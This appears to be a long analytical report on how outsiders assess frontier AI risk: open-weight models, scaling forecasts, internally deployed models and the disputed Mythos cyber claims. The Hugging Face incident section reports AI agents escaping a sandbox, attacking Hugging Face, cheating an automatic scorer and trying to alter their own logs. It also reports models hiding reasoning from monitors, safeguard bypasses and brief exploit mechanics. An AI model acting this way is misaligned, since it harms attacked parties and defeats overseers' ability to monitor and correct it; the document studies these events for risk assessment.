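On CAISI's scale, every 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by about three. The open model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, from the same month, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 13 times better. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. An outsider who tried the open model a few times might reasonably conclude that AI could not yet do the task.

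An open model's success at a dangerous task is stronger evidence about closed models than its failure is. If an open model can break into a computer network, a closed model that scores much higher on hacking tests very probably can too, unless its safeguards stop it. But if the open model fails, the closed one may still succeed.

### What the weights permit

A researcher who has a model's weights can record the numbers the model computes while producing its answer, whereas a person using a chat service can only send text and read the reply. If one pattern of numbers appears whenever the model seems to recognise that it is being tested, the researcher can suppress that pattern and see whether the model behaves differently. This helps show whether the pattern causes the behaviour. AISI says that some of its safety research requires access to weights. It also points out that a provider can't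 change or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so other researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model years later.

Anyone with a model's weights can also continue its training on new examples, known as fine-tuning, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original run. A tester can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests and then measure how well it carries them out. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo refusal training easily.

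Testers have easily got past the safeguards on recent open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but complied after a few repeated attempts. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They published through Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and reported that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but others can easily check the finding about GLM-5.3, and CAISI had already found that the safeguards on GLM-5.3's predecessor allowed help with developing cyberattacks.

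An experiment with the web browser Firefox shows how much outsiders can learn this way. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of its security fixes before the fixes reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from such fixes to the flaws they repaired. It built working attacks on six recent releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each in computing. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a victim's files and steal passwords. Anyone with the weights can try to repeat this result without relying on a developer's claims. But the result appeared about six months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was, according to Fasano and colleagues, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks of this kind by itself.

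Testing a model costs far less than training one. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same attempt cost about $85 with the Claude models they matched most closely.

Studying a large model's internals takes more equipment. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up a terabyte at one byte per weight. A standard H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so just loading the model takes 13 chips. Compressing it to half a byte per weight reduces this to seven, which a well-equipped academic group might have, but fine-tuning all the weights takes several times as much memory. Smaller models are easier to study but further from the frontier. Mozilla found that the best open model that runs on one server scored ten points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index,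 and the best that runs on a single chip scored 23 points below.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Outsiders therefore can't retrain these models with some of the data removed, an experiment that only fully open models such as OLMo allow.

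Findings about an open model's tendencies may not apply to closed models at all. Two models with similar benchmark scores can behave very differently if they were trained differently after the main run, as happened with the models that researchers trained to sound warm. Saying that Kimi K3.1 Pro is three months behind Claude makes sense for ability but has no clear meaning for honesty.

### Why smaller models can mislead

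Researchers who can't study a frontier model often study a series of small ones and extrapolate. The basis for this is the scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as training grows. In a simple form,

error = floor + a × (training compute)^(−b)

The error measures how badly the model predicts the next token, averaged over a large body of text. The floor is the part of the error that no amount of training removes. Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from small training runs, and the formula can then predict the average error of a much larger model quite accurately.

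A model's average error across all tokens is a poor guide to any particular ability. Perhaps one token in a million concerns how to make a virus more contagious. A model could go from ignorance to expertise on that subject with almost no change in that average.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a long dispute over whether some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, at which models do no better than chance until they reach a certain scale and then improve sharply. Examples included multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a "mirage" caused by the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that all-or-nothing scores can jump while the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens improve smoothly.

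A simulated attack that AISI uses, called "The Last Ones", shows how this can happen. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step and can't retry. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time (0.9^32). At 95% per step it completes the attack 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52% of the time. AISI counts completed steps, so it would see steady progress where a tester who counted only completed attacks would see a jump from 3% to 52%.

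Schaeffer's point helps forecasters, because a smoother metric can give earlier warning. It is less reassuring about the danger itself, because the owner of a network cares whether an attack succeeds, and that probability does rise steeply.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that some jumps in ability may be real breaks rather than artefacts, occurring when a model's prediction error falls below a certain level. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes related evidence that abilities follow prediction error more closely than they follow the number of parameters.

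Researchers have found several ways to predict an ability before it appears. One method, PassUntil, has a small model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeds. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries would probably score zero on an ordinary test with 100 attempts, but repeated sampling can detect that rate and show whether it is rising. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale, and used the shift to estimate the scale at which it would emerge without fine-tuning. Their method requires control over the model's training, so outsiders can apply it to open-weight models but not through an ordinary chat service.

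The best-known success in predicting a large model's performance from smaller ones came from a developer. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But results on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew. This is a serious limitation for judging risk, which often depends on whether a model can do one particular dangerous thing.

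Forecasts from training compute alone are even less reliable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which models trained with similar compute differed widely because later training had brought out latent abilities in some of them. It therefore estimates the best performance that models reach with a given amount of compute, rather than the average. This is better suited to risk assessment because the average would understate what a skilled developer could achieve.

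Recent tests show that one safety-relevant behaviour, the ability to carry out long cyberattacks unaided, has changed a great deal as models have advanced. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled, and AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warns that the lag it has measured between open and closed models does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of scale, because generations of models differ in training data and methods too.

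Resistance to misuse has not improved as fast as ability. GLM-5.3 is more capable than GLM-5.2, yet Fasano and colleagues still got past its safeguards with simple techniques. What a developer does after the main training run can make a more capable model safer or less safe, so a trend among small models is a poor guide to a large model's safeguards.

Extrapolation works best with a "ladder" of models, trained by the same method at increasing sizes. A developer already has one from its preliminary experiments. Outsiders mostly have models from different companies, which differ in both method and size, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. They could build their own ladder, and a model trained with a thousandth of Grok 4's compute would cost only about half a million dollars. But to forecast what the next Grok will do, they would need to know how xAI plans to train it.

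## Powerful models that are used only inside the companies

Outsiders can test only the models that a developer has released or agreed to share. Developers also have models that only they can use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. The term covers systems that already do useful work there, such as writing the company's software, but not systems still in development.

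A developer may use a model internally before releasing it because the model is useful immediately, while safety tests and safeguards take time. The most valuable use may be AI research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a company with such a system might gain more from keeping it than from selling access. Developers also build experimental models that they never intend to sell, and they may hold a model back because they think it is too dangerous to release.

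An internal model often differs from the public product in what it will do and what it can access, as well as in age. Kwon and Casper note that staff often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because the users are employees rather than anonymous customers. An internal model may also have permission to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. A customer's chatbot can't do these things, even if it has the same weights.

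Once a model is public, users complain about it, researchers study it and journalists write about it. An internal model gets no such attention unless the developer chooses to discuss it or something goes wrong. Outsiders therefore have to judge the newest model from an older public one, which usually has more safeguards and fewer permissions.

### Signs of the gap in November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was widely regarded as the most important open question in pure mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026, working with Claude. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site Axios, that Alpöge used an unreleased "research" version of Claude.

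Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the Riemann hypothesis, said "I really did not see this coming at all", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

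The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the share proven to lie on that line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Outsiders could tell from this that the company had a model capable of original work on the problem, but not how close the model was to a full proof.

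A mathematical proof is unusually good evidence because people can check it without the model that helped find it. Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked it, without anyone having to trust Anthropic.

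The proof is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. By contrast, most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October each came from a single prompt. Alpöge did say that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. But the finished proof doesn't show how much computing it took or how many attempts failed, and outsiders can't test the same model on a different kind of problem, such as finding flaws in a bank's software.

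Anthropic also controlled when the public found out. Alpöge made the discovery late on Sunday, 15 November, and asked the company's chief executive about announcing it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday, and Alpöge announced the proof on Friday. Early news reports credited "the firm's Claude chatbot", but a reader who tried the public chatbot would have been using a different model.

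On 24 November, four days after the announcement, Mills reported on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen sources described as familiar with the internal debates. The sources said that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. They also said that the models had been difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or produced a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

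An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. The spokesperson added that the company had delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security. In the quoted replies, neither spokesperson disputed that the unreleased models are more powerful or gave test results that would help a reader judge the danger.

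Anonymous testimony of this kind is hard to weigh. The reporter knows who the sources are and can ask how they know what they say, but readers can't tell whether a source ran the tests or only heard about them. Two dozen accounts are also weaker evidence if many of them go back to the same few conversations. Worried employees have more reason to call a journalist than contented ones do, so the article is a poor guide to how common the worry is. Money could bias a source in either direction. An employee with shares might gain if people believe the company has extraordinary technology, or lose if public alarm leads to strict regulation.

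Still, so many sources would be surprising if there were no serious dispute inside the companies. The article is good evidence that some staff at both companies think their unreleased models are unsafe, but much weaker evidence that those staff are right. A documented case from four months earlier supports the narrower claim that developers have had trouble containing such models.

### The Hugging Face incident

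On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a large online library of AI models and datasets, announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. An agent is an AI model that can carry out a series of actions on a computer by itself. The company used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events after the safeguards of commercial frontier models blocked its requests. It still did not know which model was involved in the attack, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

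The attackers were OpenAI models undergoing an internal evaluation, so both guesses were wrong. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had never released. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet, to contain them. The models got out of the sandbox and into Hugging Face by combining previously unknown software flaws with login credentials that people had left exposed online.

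OpenAI published a detailed chronology on 26 August. The table sets it beside what the public knew at each point.

| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents in a shared store of software, and others soon join in | Nothing |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to the agents' message board; they advise that the evaluation need not stop | Nothing |
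| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have gained administrator control of the software store, and take it offline | Nothing |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI does not notice | Nothing |
| 16 July | No one has connected the intrusion with OpenAI's tests | An unidentified AI agent has attacked Hugging Face |
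| 19–20 July | A third alert leads staff to evidence of their own models' involvement | The same |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first statement | OpenAI's models were responsible |

Hugging Face detected the break-in first. OpenAI had earlier warnings that its agents were attacking its own systems, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the messages between agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

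For most of the five days between Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's statement, then, OpenAI did not know about its role and so was not concealing it. It published its statement quickly, the day after it found the connection. But it had known since 5 July that agents under test had taken over one of its internal systems, and nobody at Hugging Face had any reason to prepare for such an attack.

OpenAI's first statement gave a misleading impression. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the later chronology, the alert came three days after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI also called the model "pre-release", then explained on 28 July that it was a research prototype never intended for release. On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI staff disclosed that agents had been exchanging messages since May.

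The explanation for the agents' attack also changed. OpenAI first said that they had broken in to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours. They most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting their answers. Some tried to alter the logs of their own actions. Tampering with logs is more worrying than stealing answers, because developers rely on logs to find out what their models have done.

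About 1,200 agents used the message board during the week under investigation, and 700 of them joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. An outsider who tested the commercial version of Sol to understand the incident would therefore be studying the less active model, with its safeguards on. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model.

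METR and Redwood Research had unusually good access, including to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and took no payment from OpenAI. But their agreement with the company limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, and they worked almost entirely with data from 7 to 13 July. They did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended or whether OpenAI's own account was accurate. OpenAI's report omitted the exact instructions given to the agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Without them, it is hard to say how much the wording of the task encouraged what happened.

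Some people suspected a publicity stunt. The programmer Simon Willison found 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one online discussion of the incident. He replied in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) that Hugging Face would have to be part of the conspiracy. This is a good answer, since Hugging Face reported the attack before it knew who was responsible. The evidence that an unreleased model led the attack is less independent, because it comes from OpenAI's records.

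### What outsiders could have foreseen

The day after OpenAI's statement, Epoch AI argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the models' ability to carry out such an attack should not have surprised anyone. Public benchmarks and expert assessments had already implied that frontier models could do it with their safeguards disabled.

ExploitGym had reported results in May on 898 tasks drawn from real software flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, completed 157 of them (about 17%), and GPT-5.5 completed 120 (about 13%). AISI had found that a later Mythos model and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network, which it estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular, which tests AI models' hacking skills, reported that Sol had discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used software. On Epoch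 AI's index of hacking ability, Mythos and Sol were both far above the earlier trend.

The argument is persuasive even though Epoch AI made it with hindsight. The tests came from several organisations and used different methods. The tests did not cover OpenAI's research prototype, but a more capable model could very probably do whatever Sol could. Outsiders still depended on the companies for some of this evidence, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had helped run ExploitGym on their models.

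Ability was only one of the conditions for the incident. The chance that a given test run leads to a break-in can be written as

P(break-in) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(succeeds, if it tries)

Here "able" means that the model has the necessary hacking skill, and the last term depends on the sandbox, the monitoring and the target's defences. Epoch AI's evidence supported a high estimate for the first term but provided little information about the other two. Epoch AI treated whether the model would choose to act as a separate question, and conceded that the exact details would have been hard to predict.

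There was at least one public hint about that choice. AISI had described a model that was accidentally given an impossible hacking task and responded by trying to get into the testing system. But one case does not show how often this happens, and rare behaviour is especially hard for outsiders to measure. If a model tries to break out in one run in 10,000, a tester who does 300 runs has about a 3% chance of seeing it at least once, while a developer that does 100,000 should expect about ten attempts. These numbers are only illustrative and assume that runs are independent, which they were not at OpenAI, because agents passed successful techniques to one another.

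Inside access can help outsiders assess risk factors that benchmarks leave out. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR considered whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it. It expected them to be able to make one substantially more robust within months.

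METR's warning matched what went wrong at OpenAI more closely than the benchmarks did, because it covered the models' tendencies and the companies' monitoring as well as hacking skill. But it was still a judgement about what was plausible, and Hugging Face could not have learned from it that an attack was coming in July. The companies could also redact private information or withdraw from the exercise without the public being told. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its decisions, such as how hard to push back on redactions.

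### Missing safeguards and gaps in the law

The Hugging Face incident was one of several. Gioino (2026) reports in *"We can't trust them completely"* that Claude models hacked three companies during Anthropic's tests. Anthropic said in July that the models had been running without the safety monitoring and classifiers (automatic filters) that it uses on public versions. In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

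Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing. Chan also said that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have actually used the model. The companies have confirmed in statements that safeguards were off in some of the tests that went wrong. It is less certain that missing safeguards caused those incidents. Chan called the missing safeguards "potentially a factor" but pointed to no specific case.

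Measuring a model's full ability requires turning off its safeguards. The sandbox and the monitoring are then the main protection for everyone else, and at OpenAI both failed.

Laws on AI offer limited help, according to Kwon and Casper. They examined the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as these stood in January 2026. Kwon did the work as a fellow at GovAI, so the paper and Chan's remarks are not wholly independent. But the paper's claims about the laws are easier to check because the texts are public.

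It is often unclear whether the rules cover an internal model. The EU's act applies when a company puts a system into service for its "own use", but exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The California and New York laws address internal use but do not define key terms such as "extensively". The federal bill would allow enforcement only after a company had released a system externally. Whether the rules cover a model like OpenAI's prototype could depend on these words. Only a small number of staff used the prototype, for internal research, and a company could argue that such use was not extensive and was purely for research.

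The rules are also better suited to products that change with each release than to internal systems that change all the time. A developer can keep training an internal model, connect it to new tools or give it new permissions without announcing a new version. California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal use but do not specify which changes call for an earlier update. At OpenAI, the break-in at Hugging Face came 60 days after the first message on the agents' board, which is less than one quarterly reporting period. Under the EU code, the developer decides whether a change is important enough to require a new assessment.

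The third problem Kwon and Casper identify is that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. The federal bill would let officials demand code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Similarly, the plaintiffs whom Cen and colleagues studied needed evidence to justify their request for evidence. In the EU, a developer must give regulators a detailed report on a model when it puts the model on the market. For a model used only internally, the main document is a general description of the company's approach to safety.

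California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours. Neither deadline helps until the developer recognises that an incident is under way. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in. An inspector with that kind of access at OpenAI could have seen the alert of 27 June, as OpenAI's own staff did before letting the evaluation continue.

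## Danger claims whose evidence cannot be published: the case of Claude Mythos

A developer that believes its model is dangerous may be unable to show the public why. Suppose the model finds a new way to break into a web browser. Publishing the method would prove the model's ability, but criminals could use the method until everyone had installed a fix. If the developer keeps it secret, outsiders can't easily tell a true warning from an exaggerated one.

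OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is the best-known early case. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that this language model, which had 1.5 billion weights, could write convincing passages of text. It warned that people might use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, and released only a version about a twelfth of the size. Some researchers dismissed the warning as publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already trained and published a model of the same size using about $50,000 worth of computing.

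OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, whose writing is poor by today's standards. Its wider worry was sound, since people now use much better models for scams and propaganda. Outsiders could judge the warning for themselves because OpenAI published samples of the full model's writing and anyone could run the small version. Publishing a sample fake news story does little harm, but publishing a working attack on a browser could help people use it.

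### What Anthropic published in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model so they could repair important software before models with similar abilities became widely available.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unfixed, so the team described only a few in detail.

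One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each range was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could send a start number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed. OpenBSD then treated the number as both lower than one limit and higher than another, which should be impossible. It deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. The search that found this flaw and several dozen others took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

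A second flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, let anyone on the internet take full control of a machine that shared files in a certain way. The file-sharing program copied up to 400 bytes into a space with room for 96. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the exploit with no human help after the first request.

Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time. Given known flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so success did not mean an exploit could take over a real user's computer.

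The largest claim was that the model had found thousands more high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Contractors who reviewed 198 of its reports gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic extrapolated that, if these results held for the remaining reports, the model had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

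Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the secrecy made some claims hard to verify, and offered partial proof using cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a document into a short string. They used SHA-3, for which nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string or find a second document that gives the same string. Anthropic published 15 strings for flaws and exploits that it was keeping secret, and promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Anyone can then compute the document's hash and, if it matches the published string, confirm that Anthropic had that exact document in April.

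Publishing hashes does constrain a developer, but only narrowly. As Carlini and colleagues noted, a hash proves nothing about the contents of a file, which could be empty. A dishonest developer could also publish hashes of a hundred guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Even if Anthropic revealed the files behind all 15 hashes, they would not establish a claim about thousands.

### What critics asked and what AISI measured

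Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates (how often the model reports flaws that aren't there) and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She also argued that withholding the model suited Anthropic's image as the safety-first company while preventing experts from checking its claims. Ajder, another expert quoted in the same article, disagreed that this was "security theatre" and thought the claims substantial.

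In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the published examples a "highlight reel". A model that finds a famous old bug is impressive if it also raises ten false alarms, but nearly useless if it raises ten thousand. Schneier also objected to one private company choosing which critical systems would get help first.

Tom's Hardware criticised Anthropic for basing a claim about thousands of flaws on 198 manual reviews. A sample of 198 can be large enough if it is random, but this one probably wasn't, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers first. The reviews also measured agreement about severity, which is different from the share of reports that are real.

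Anthropic had partly answered the question about false positives. Most of the flaws it described involved a program reading or writing memory it shouldn't, which an existing tool can detect automatically. Carlini and colleagues said they had not yet found a false positive when using this check, but they had no similarly reliable check for flaws in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in.

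Britain's AISI had access to the model and tested it directly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level. Mythos Preview was also the first to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

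With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones, since nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

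In April, Claude Mythos could not complete AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

AISI's tests are strong evidence that Mythos Preview had unusual hacking skill, but only indirect evidence about the secret list of flaws, which AISI did not evaluate.

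### Could public models find the same flaws?

Most outsiders could not use Mythos Preview, but they could test whether public models would reproduce its published discoveries. If those models found the same flaws, Mythos Preview would be a smaller advance than Anthropic suggested, and restricting access to it would provide less protection. Three security companies tried this in April, and their headlines contradicted one another.

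Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE uses AI to find and repair software flaws, tested small, inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used two leading closed models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) used the same two models plus Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. It tested each model on a whole file of code and then on just the function that contained the flaw.

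| Test | What the models received | Runs per model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The flawed function and some background | 1 | All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw; one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw |
| Semgrep, whole file | The right file and a simple prompt | 8 | No complete explanation of either flaw |
| Semgrep, one function | The flawed function and a simple prompt | 8 | A complete explanation of the OpenBSD flaw in 4 of 40 runs, one of which still concluded that the code was safe |
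| Vidoc | The right file, which the model divided into chunks for separate agents | 3 | Both models always found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library; only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw, all three times; partial results on two other flaws |

Sceptics often cited Fort's finding that eight out of eight models spotted the flaw. The smallest of them uses only 3.6 billion weights for each token and costs 11 cents per million tokens. But someone had already done much of the work by picking out one suspicious function from a whole operating system. Fort acknowledged this, and wrote that the experiment did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

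A reader of Fort's article then gave the corrected version of the function to one of the models, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated this check with six models, three times each. Only one model recognised the corrected code as safe every time, and 12 of the 18 runs produced a false alarm. At that rate, a scan of 1,000 functions containing a single real flaw would produce about 666 false alarms along with the one correct report. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from a single function, but it shows why recognising a flaw in isolated code is weak evidence that a model can find one in practice.

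Semgrep's whole-file test is closer to a real search, but it probably understates what public models can do. Semgrep called its own prompt "naive", whereas Anthropic's set-up let the model run the software, add debugging code and test hypotheses over a long session. A public model might do much better with the same set-up.

Vidoc's results suggest that a large part of the success came from how Vidoc organised the search. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's, where agents each concentrated on one chunk and could consult the rest of the code. The importance of how the search is organised is Fort's main argument about AI security in general.

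Vidoc still told the models which file to examine. Anthropic also assigned each agent a file, but it ran agents across many files and had to separate the real findings from the rest. Vidoc divided the FreeBSD file into 42 chunks and did not report how many false alarms came from the other 41. It also didn't try to build exploits, where Anthropic had reported the largest improvement. Fort asked models only to reason about an exploit, and none proposed Mythos Preview's solution of splitting an attack too long for one network request across several.

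AISLE later tried to remove the advantage of hand-picked code. Its *System Over Model* reports that AISLE's automated scanner found the FreeBSD flaw with very small models, without anyone selecting the function. The blogger clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. One model found the flaw on a second run, but the scanner had buried it among false positives.

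New discoveries are better evidence than rediscoveries, because nobody knows in advance where to look. AISLE reported that FreeBSD had credited AISLE and Anthropic with three security advisories each in the same release cycle. This shows that a company without access to Mythos Preview could find real flaws in the same software, but not how much human expertise went into finding them.

All three companies had a commercial interest in the answer, because customers would have less reason to buy their tools if a single restricted model were decisive. Vidoc ended its article by offering its own product, and Semgrep called one of its results, which favoured combining AI with conventional code analysis, "not unwelcome". But the companies published enough about their methods for others to find the weak points, as Fort's reader did within two days, while nobody outside Project Glasswing could test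 Anthropic's claims in the same way.

### Which April claims held up

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software. By 2 November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them real. Anthropic pays the firms, and the figure includes real flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The dashboard also combines findings from Mythos Preview with those from other Claude models. Even so, a rate this high rules out the possibility that most of the secret findings were false positives.

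The severity claim looks weaker. The dashboard compares the model's severity ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings. The ratings match 88% of the time, almost the same rate as in April. But the firms agreed with only 170 of the model's 302 critical ratings, and rated most of the other 132 findings high. In all, the firms rated 189 findings critical and 1,222 high. The claim of thousands of serious flaws is plausible, given that the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of nearly 38,000 candidates, but the claim of more than a thousand critical ones remains unconfirmed.

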